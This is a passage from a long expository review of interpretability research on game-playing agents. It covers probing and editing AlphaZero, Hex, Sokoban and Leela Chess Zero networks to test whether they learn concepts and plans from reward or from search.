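A fully connected network with random weights has no built-in bias towards any arrangement of cells, so its selectivity should be about zero on average. A high score is therefore evidence of something the network learned in training. A low score is harder to interpret. For example, probes also detected the ladder concepts easily on scrambled boards, perhaps because these patterns occur only along the edges and have few possible forms.

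Short-term concepts had high selectivity in the trained agent, and long-term concepts slightly less. Probes did best on the middle layers for long-term concepts and on the last layers for short-term ones, and the same held in networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Recognising that a bridge wins at once may take more processing, since the network must relate it to both edges. Alternatively, short-term concepts may be encoded near the output because they directly determine the next move.

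### The order of events

To see whether the agent could use the concepts, the researchers built 100 behavioural tests for each. The tests for connecting patterns resemble the position above. The opponent intrudes on the pattern, and the agent loses unless it follows the one winning line of play. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the moves chosen by the tree search and those preferred by the policy output alone.

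The first sign of progress came before the agent could pass. In a growing share of tests, the correct move's score rose well above the average for all moves, though another move often still scored higher. About halfway through training, the search began to pass more tests, and the policy output followed. For the bridge, Lovering and colleagues place the change from this partial information to usable understanding at about 60% of the way through. Probe accuracy began to rise later than success on the behavioural tests, and both levelled off near the end. (Jones saved checkpoints at intervals that grew exponentially with computation. If "halfway" counts checkpoints, the agent reached that point after much less than half of its total computation. The order of events is the same either way.)

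The agent got better at answering attacks on bridges before its network showed signs of encoding which cells touch. The researchers looked for this encoding by comparing the first-layer weights attached to each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always true neighbours on the board, but this match started to improve only after the first gains on the behavioural tests. The search could produce those earlier gains because it applies the rules of Hex, which determine when a chain is complete.

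### How the network could learn the bridge from search

The 3×3 position shows how this could work. Suppose White has just played b2, leaving five empty cells, and an untrained network gives each a probability of about 20%. When the search tries c2, Black wins immediately. When it tries any of the other four cells, it can find White's winning reply at c2. Its simulations therefore concentrate on Black's move at c2.

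If the search gives c2 a probability of 90% and the other moves 2.5% each, the policy term of the training loss is 1.61, and it would fall to 0.46 if the network matched the search. Similar positions come up all over the board with different stones around them, so memorising individual positions would help little. A function that recognises a broken bridge and picks the remaining cell lowers the loss on all of them. Once the network computes that function, later searches can use fewer simulations on bridges and go deeper.

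In earlier work on Hex, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*) trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network alone, without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a single node.

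The network learns from search only when the search result differs from the network's own output. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first choice can fill a training set with positions that contain little new information about moves. The search result must also be correct when it differs, and in Nim the network's output can lead the search to a wrong result.

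Game results alone might still have taught the same concepts, since they train the value output. Anthony and colleagues continued training the same Hex network in two ways, one using moves found by search and the other using REINFORCE, a standard method that learns from game results without search. The network trained on search moves improved faster and became stronger. This shows that search moves trained the network better than game results did, but not that reward alone would have failed, because both runs started from a network that had already imitated a search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about search in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. In most of the environments tested, search helped mainly by providing targets for the policy and more informative training data.

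### What the order of events leaves unproved

The Hex results fit this mechanism but don't establish it. Lovering and colleagues say they ran no causal test. They did not check, for example, whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe fails to detect the concept. The search and the network could also have improved for a common reason, such as a better value output, with the benefit appearing first in the search.

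The measurements may account for part of the delay. The study dated the start of learning to the first 5% rise above the baseline, a threshold that may be easier to reach in pass rate than in probe accuracy. An agent could also pass the behavioural tests just by noticing that the opponent is about to complete a chain and blocking it. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern still mattered. Even so, a search can find a block in the 3×3 position by looking two moves ahead, with no general idea of a bridge. In the early checkpoints, then, search may be finding only the move that a player who understood the concept would make.

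Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) later ran the missing causal test of whether search shapes behaviour, using two other games, Gomoku (five in a row) and Go. In *When Search Teaches Style*, they trained AlphaZero-style agents, some with a hand-written rule that steered the search toward urgent attacking and defensive moves during training. The rule changed neither the reward nor the network's inputs, so it could affect the weights only through the search's choices and the resulting games. All agents within a comparison started from the same random weights.

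The researchers then switched the rule off and counted how often each agent made a necessary defensive move. In Gomoku, the rate was 13.8% for agents trained without the rule and 26.3% for agents trained with a rule that restricted their search to urgent moves. In Go, the rates were 0.6% and 33.8%. Raising the probability of urgent moves taught the defence about as well as forbidding all other moves. With the rule on, every agent defended close to 100% of the time, so most of the skill remained in the search.

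The network learned something narrow. In a further test of one set of Gomoku agents, the agent trained with the restrictive rule found 17.3% of the defences in familiar kinds of pattern, and the agent trained without it found none. On 1,500 positions with unfamiliar patterns, the first agent found 67 defences and the second found 48. A concept has to work on new cases, so Li and colleagues have shown that a network can learn a habit from search, but not that it can learn a general concept this way. They measured behaviour and did not probe the activations.

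The result favours the limited reading, because the goal and the network stayed the same and the defence became common only when the search supplied examples of it. But the training runs were small, with about 1,300 games per agent in Go. A defender of the strong reading can reply that ordinary self-play would eventually have produced the defence with more optimization pressure.

### Dead cells and the limits of a win-or-lose reward

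The Hex agent did worst on the concepts that mark useless moves. *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game* (Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues, 2007) defines a cell as dead if the colour of a stone placed there cannot affect the theoretical outcome. In the 3×3 position, a1, b1, a3 and c3 are all dead, because Black wins with either b2 or c2 and White wins only with both. A cell is captured if a player can make it dead.

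To test these two concepts, Lovering and colleagues had the agent continue games against itself from boards that contained such cells. It passed if it never filled them. The agent improved during training, but at the end it still wasted moves on them in about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected these concepts, especially dead cells, less well than the others.

Much of this happens because AlphaZero's reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. Suppose that White, in the 3×3 position, plays the dead cell a1. Black can win immediately at b2 or c2, but can also play the dead cell c3, wait for White to attack the bridge, and win a move later. The search doesn't correct this either, because when all the leading moves have nearly the same value, its visits largely follow the network's existing preferences. The network then trains on those visits, so it largely relearns the same preferences.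 In one self-play game that the researchers analysed by hand, the agent gave a higher probability to a move that prolonged the game than to one that won at once, and valued both above 0.98. AlphaZero was similarly indifferent between stalemate and checkmate in the chess variant where both win.

Dead cells matter while a game is still undecided, because filling one amounts to passing and can lose a close game. This may be why the agent learned to avoid them most of the time. They matter more to a program that must prove which side wins. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) studies patterns whose empty cells such a program can fill in without changing the result, and cells it can ignore when looking for a winning move. MoHex has hand-written routines for ruling out inferior moves, and its developers also programmed it to finish games as quickly as possible.

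The agent's weakness is therefore not a counterexample to the strong reading, which covers only the concepts needed for the goal. An agent can win every game of Hex while wasting moves in positions it has already won. A small penalty for each move would make the search favor quicker wins, so on both the strong and the limited reading, an agent trained this way should fill fewer dead cells.

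## Searching AlphaZero for chess concepts unknown to humans

The chess and Hex probes tested for concepts that people had already named, so they could not find one that nobody had thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero without a list of known concepts. They extracted candidate concepts from the program's search and network, discarded most of them with two filters, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

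### Concepts as teachable units of knowledge

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it leaves out everything irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. This suggests a practical test in which a second player, human or machine, studies examples of a concept. If the player then does better on new examples, the concept is teachable.

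A concept can pass this test without having a name. It is represented by a vector v with one entry for each activation in a layer of AlphaZero's network. The product v·z gives a number for any position with activations z, so v defines a function of the position, as a linear probe does. Unlike a probe's weights, v is found without human labels.

### Extracting a vector from the search

Tree search can stand in for the labels because it keeps a record of the lines it rejected. From one starting position, the researchers took the line that AlphaZero preferred and a line that its search rated worse. If some concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in the worse one. Let z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ be a layer's activations t moves into the better and worse lines. The researchers looked for v by solving

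minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for all t ≤ T

where T is the length of the lines. As with the penalty on the chess probes, keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most entries to zero, which is how the method enforces the "unit" part of the definition. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so a working version also has to require some minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move, the better line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1, −1), and after two moves by (2, −1, 3). With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first activation is higher in the better line both times, so the method keeps it and drops the others.

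Many vectors can satisfy the constraints from a single pair of lines, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off later from the preferred one, each with its own constraints. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

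To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compares two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger version scores about 61% against the weaker. It then selects positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' policy outputs favoured different moves.

The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and computed the *rank* of each layer's activations, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. At layer 19, the end of the network's main stack of blocks, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took these differences as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts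 missing from human games, and searched both layers.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or repeated something familiar. The first filter tested whether a student, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, could learn anything from a vector. For each vector, the researchers collected *prototypes*, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They needed a student that could play chess but rarely found AlphaZero's moves in these positions, so they chose the latest checkpoint whose top move matched AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of them. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

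The student trained on some of the prototypes, with gradient descent lowering

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of move probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The researchers then tested the student on prototypes it had not seen. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the teacher's moves.

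Students learned more from the prototypes. For the concepts that the paper plots, training the step-16,000 checkpoint for 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised it to a level that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. However, training on prototypes also improved the student's moves in random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the prototypes being unusually instructive in general, rather than from the concept they share.

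The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers computed k basis directions from the activations for human games and another k from those for AlphaZero's games. They measured how accurately v could be rebuilt from each set:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

A vector passed only if this difference was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidate vectors would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 of those would pass the second.

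### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. In phase 1, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told that the puzzles were grouped. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In phase 2, the players studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but received no verbal explanation. In phase 3, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts.

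| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern imply at least 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

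In one puzzle from phase 1, the players had to find White's ninth move. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most strong players would, but AlphaZero puts it on g5. Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it. White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move.

The reason appears four moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange pieces on d4 until White's queen is there, and Black's knight moves to g4. White captures the knight, lets Black's bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop. By textbook values, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter of Black's king, and the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move.

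The grandmaster who received this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Players described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

### How strong is the evidence for new concepts?

The study had only four players, so one unusual score could change the overall result. Each player studied different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one person. There was also no comparison group, so phase 3 scores could have risen because the puzzles happened to be easier, or because phase 2 encouraged the players to look for strange moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That makes the effect less likely, but they didn't measure it.

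The researchers gave their student network a better control than their human students. They could have had a matching group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games in phase 2 and then take the same final test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard called ultra-strong learning, under which a machine's teaching must raise human performance above what people achieve without it. The chess study did not make this comparison. That paper also cites an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably infer a rule from examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned.

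*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human Go players improved in the years after AlphaGo, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. This broader evidence supports the claim that game-playing programs find ideas people can use, but it doesn't show that the vectors extracted from AlphaZero contain such ideas.

The ranks are weak evidence of novelty. A rank can count a direction along which activations hardly vary, and a direction need not mean anything to a chess player. AlphaZero's games could also have a higher rank just because their positions are more varied. The researchers respond that the raw board inputs had almost the same rank in both collections, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. But the same pieces can appear on the same squares in both collections in very different combinations, so this check cannot rule out greater variety as the explanation.

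The novelty score has a related problem because the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from directions in those games than from directions in human games. The score also depends on what people play, not on everything they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use, because their opponents avoid it, could count as unique to AlphaZero.

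Even a concept that passes every filter may be a new combination of old ones. One concept involves provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen, both ideas that masters already knew. In the journal version, a comparison with human-labelled concepts links it to Stockfish's space score and to recapturing pieces. The researchers don't count this as an objection, because their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. They concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

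Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, offers a stricter way to judge novelty. He distinguishes *implicit* concepts, which change which available moves a player examines first, from *explicit* concepts, which make a new kind of step available. The mathematician Leonhard Euler created an explicit concept when he proved that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. His new step was to count the bridges at each landmass instead of trying routes. Asvin G. classes what AlphaGo's policy learned as implicit because the legal moves never change, and AlphaZero's concepts are implicit for the same reason.

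However, if a concept is defined as a function that works on new cases, a combination can be a new concept. Having both bishops is also a combination, and players find it useful enough to name. The study gives reasonable evidence that a reward for winning produced useful distinctions that people had not labeled in advance, since the vectors came from AlphaZero's search and helped another network choose moves in positions it had not seen. The evidence that these distinctions were beyond human chess knowledge is weaker.

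Neither this study nor the chess variants can show whether the strong or the limited reading is correct, because search supplied a target for every training position. The teachability filter also kept only concepts that a network could learn from a small set of labelled examples. If AlphaZero had failed to learn some concept that winning requires, there would have been no vector for this method to extract.

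### Later attempts to describe and test the concepts

AlphaZero is unavailable outside DeepMind, so *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the idea of contrasting better and worse lines to another chess program. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features at once, so it doesn't need a separate optimisation for each concept.

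In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between human and machine concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that their method detects poorly. The network also learned chess through sequence prediction, so the results are weak evidence about how concepts are learned from reward.

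Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, has since worked on how to name machine concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for these concepts because existing words carry human meanings. Naming a concept would also allow a more direct test of whether people recognise it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes showing people new boards and asking them to predict whether a given machine concept applies. In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters only had to find AlphaZero's move, which they could do by calculation without recognising the concept.

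*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) defines each concept explicitly, as a short program that returns true or false for a chess position. One such program checks whether the player to move is ahead in material. Language models wrote the programs, and the researchers kept a program if it returned true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and didn't largely duplicate another. They then tested whether these programs could explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another.

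The test used positions that follow from the better move, positions that follow from the worse move, and near misses. A near miss starts with the better move but includes a later mistake that loses the advantage. A program's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of the near miss, so it had not captured why the move was good.

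The best set of programs, from the language model Claude Fable 5, averaged 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the same model simply proposed explanations for each position. Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, though the confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) included an even split. Press and Golubev do not claim that their programs reproduce an engine's internal reasoning.

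In the grandmaster study, a player who learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, odd-looking moves could have scored better in phase 3 without learning any particular concept. The study would have been stronger with puzzles that resembled the prototypes but where the natural move was correct, because these would have shown whether players were relying on that general pattern.

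## Sokoban and chess: testing whether learned plans are used

The AlphaZero and Hex probes left open whether a network uses the concepts it encodes. Researchers have tested this in two networks by changing the activations that seem to represent future moves. One plays the puzzle game Sokoban and learned from reward alone, while the other plays chess and learned by copying a tree search.

### An agent that learned Sokoban without search

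In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In this small level, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and . a target:

```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @$.  $.#
#   ######
##########
```

Pushing the nearer box right puts it on a target immediately but blocks the corridor, so the player can never get behind the farther box. The solution is to push the nearer box up, walk through the corridor, push the farther box onto its target, and then come back for the nearer one.

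In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on levels with four boxes. An agent earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step, and each level ended after at most 120 steps. Informative rewards are therefore more frequent than in chess, and an agent can earn some before it can solve a level. But these rewards can also encourage bad moves. In the level above, the tempting push earns a point immediately, but the agent then loses about 1.2 points in step penalties before time runs out. Solving the level in 19 moves would instead earn it 11.81 points.

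The agent was *model-free*, which means that its designers gave it neither the rules of Sokoban nor a separate simulator for trying out moves. After each action a, training changed the weights in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is an estimate of the reward that followed, v is the reward the network had predicted, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. If the network predicted 6 points and the estimate came to 9, the action becomes more likely. Unlike AlphaZero's search targets, this formula never indicates which other action would have been better.

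The designers chose a network that suits a grid. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. The researchers call each pass a *tick*. The network also carries its activations from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of the test levels. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about five percentage points when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. They took this as a sign of planning, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation.

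### A plan laid out on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in an agent of the same design. They probed for two concepts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Unlike material in chess, these concepts describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers had to see the rest of the game before they could label a position.

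Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the activations than from the raw board. A probe given only the 32 activations for one square did almost as well as one also given those for the eight surrounding squares, so each square's activations contain the information about what will happen there. The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of upcoming actions. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board, even though they were given a whole layer's activations. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares rather than as a list of moves.

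Decoding the arrows at each tick showed how the agent formed its plans. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, often in several parts of the board at once. The agent also revised its plans. In levels built around a corridor like the one above, it often started with an arrow that pushed the nearer box into the entrance. With more time, a path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the arrow changed.

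The agent needed more steps for longer corridors. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. A process that extends paths square by square would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that recognizing familiar layouts would.

The agent can also give itself more time to think. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent with a larger penalty of 0.1 per step and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of idle steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of the levels. Training never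 rewarded waiting directly, but waiting helped the agent avoid irreversible mistakes that would have reduced its reward by more than the step penalty did.

### Writing a different plan into the activations

None of this proves that the arrows influence the agent's moves. They could be a by-product of some other process that chooses the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the activations g at selected squares:

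g′ = g + w

where w is the probe's vector for the value they wanted to write in. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

The researchers ran this test on 200 levels where the agent had to choose its own path and 200 where it had to choose a path for a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

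| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors usually redirected the agent, and probes on the edited network decoded a new plan along the long route. The control was necessary because random vectors also produced the long route in nearly a third of the levels in most columns, though this varied widely between sets of vectors. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it.

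These edits can put the network into states it never reaches in play, as McGrath and colleagues warned. Bush and colleagues found that the edits succeeded less often when they scaled the vectors up too far, which they attribute to such unnatural activations. The successful edits are still good evidence, because an agent that merely malfunctioned would rarely finish a level by one particular route, but a failed edit is much harder to interpret.

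Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on harder levels. Their edit raised the probe's score for the new direction only to a chosen threshold and set the scores for the other directions to zero. Editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have pushed the box into a position where it got stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Editing the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any of the three alternatives counted. Although the probe predicted the agent's direction fairly well, the information it read had little effect on the next move.

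Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's own path more than 90% of the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's individual activations, suggests why the results differ. It found that the activations for the agent's own path matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was walking towards a distant group of boxes, so its own path mattered. Bush and colleagues also edited the whole short route at every step, while the 2024 study edited only one square.

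### Reading the plan from the weights

The 2025 study relied less on probes. Each of the 32 numbers for a square belongs to a *channel*, which holds the same kind of number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classed 59 as carrying parts of the plan. For example, a high value in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right when it is on that square.

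To test this classification, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current board. This kept the activations closer to normal than permanently setting them to zero. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered success by 41.3%. Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. For the agent's movement, the success rate of these edits rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes combined channels that drive the behaviour with others that only correlate with it.

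The weights between channels extend the plan from square to square. A high "push right" value on one square raises the "push right" value on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights extend the plan backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes from a square compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers deleted the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Training thus built part of the rules of Sokoban into the weights without the designers supplying them.

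Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to search that runs from both ends at once. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because the researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations. In the 2025 study, routes compete, but a short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. In ordinary levels, the agent therefore behaves as if it were counting steps. But the plan's activations do not represent the step penalty at all, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

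### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

The chess studies use Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program that earlier probing work had used as a substitute for AlphaZero. This version of its network is a *transformer*, a design also used in language models. Parts of the network called attention heads pass information between positions in the input, which here are the 64 squares of the board. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the network learned to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so the move probabilities it had to match already reflected look-ahead. The researchers removed the external search and tested whether the network had learned to look ahead in a single pass.

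Researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a much smaller network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A probe predicted White's second move from the network's activations for the starting position with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. AlphaZero's network had shown signs of looking one move ahead, while Leela's network encodes its own next move after the opponent's reply.

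The researchers applied *activation patching* to test whether the network uses this information. They made a small change to the puzzle, such as moving one piece, so that the original solution no longer worked. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the small network's, because simple rules of thumb would probably overlook such changes. They ran Leela on the altered position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones. If the probability of the right move fell, the original activations must have contained information that the network needed.

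In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. The piece has not moved to h4 yet, so the square's importance is hard to explain unless the network is taking the future move into account.

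The researchers also found that, in one attention head, a single number controls how much information flows from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This number had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 combined.

Patching reduces the problem of unnatural activations because every replacement comes from a real run of the network, but it doesn't eliminate it, because 63 squares hold activations from one position and one square holds activations from another. The puzzles were also unusual in that the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

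Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to White's third and fourth moves. The network still encoded some information about the fourth move, but much less. Cruz also studied positions where the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it considers both. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, combined interventions with simplified replacements for parts of the network and also reported that it reasons about moves in parallel.

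However, the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. For example, when all three moves landed on different squares, no single attention head had a strong effect. Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. An intervention can show that information about a future move affects the present one, but the network might have obtained that information by recognising a typical mating pattern. The evidence for a planning process is stronger in Sokoban, because researchers could watch paths grow and read the responsible weights.

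### Correct moves that the network finds and then rejects

A concept can influence a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which the researchers call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but was replaced by another move in the final output. When they repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these puzzles, the future moves were still readable and affected the output.

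In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Stockfish's old evaluation terms helped explain why. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations during a run, to test whether this caution caused the errors. They calculated the direction that most strongly changed the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering along random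 directions helped much less.

Steering comes closer than the AlphaZero probes to showing that concepts like king safety and threats affect a network's moves, but it doesn't show whether or where the network represents Stockfish's version of them. The researchers chose the direction for its effect on the output, so a change in how cautiously the network played was to be expected. The edit was also large, about half the typical length of the activations it altered, but it produced a net gain in solved puzzles, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for the change.

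When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have favored the correct move. They suggest that such positions probably never came up in training, so the network learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games, and training never corrected it for these exceptions. This fits the limited reading, since the goal of winning was the same in these positions and only the relevant feedback was missing. The explanation remains an inference because the researchers did not retrain the network with such positions included.

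### Learning to plan from reward and from search

The two networks learned to represent future moves from different kinds of feedback. Leela's network was trained to reproduce the results of a search in a single pass, and computing likely continuations would help it do so. A network can learn from search in this way, as the Hex results also suggested. But search is not necessary for a network to acquire planning concepts, because the Sokoban agent acquired them with no search to copy and no training target that specified future squares. It started from random weights, so reward could not have selected a plan that already existed.

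This gives the strong reading some support, because the agent developed a useful process that its training never specified. But the agent had favourable conditions. It earned points for individual boxes, and it trained on 900,000 levels of varying difficulty. Guez and colleagues found that agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of the levels they had practised on. They suggest that a large collection provides a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the agent for harder ones. The agent's grid-shaped memory also helped, since a recurrent network without it solved only 74% of the test levels after the same amount of training.

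A more direct test would keep the levels and the network but remove the points for individual boxes, so the agent is rewarded only for completing a level. If the same plans appeared, someone who holds the limited reading would have to attribute them to the easy levels that an untrained agent can complete by chance. Removing those levels too would leave the agent with the same goal but almost no feedback.

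## Go and CoinRun: concepts that training games rarely or never required

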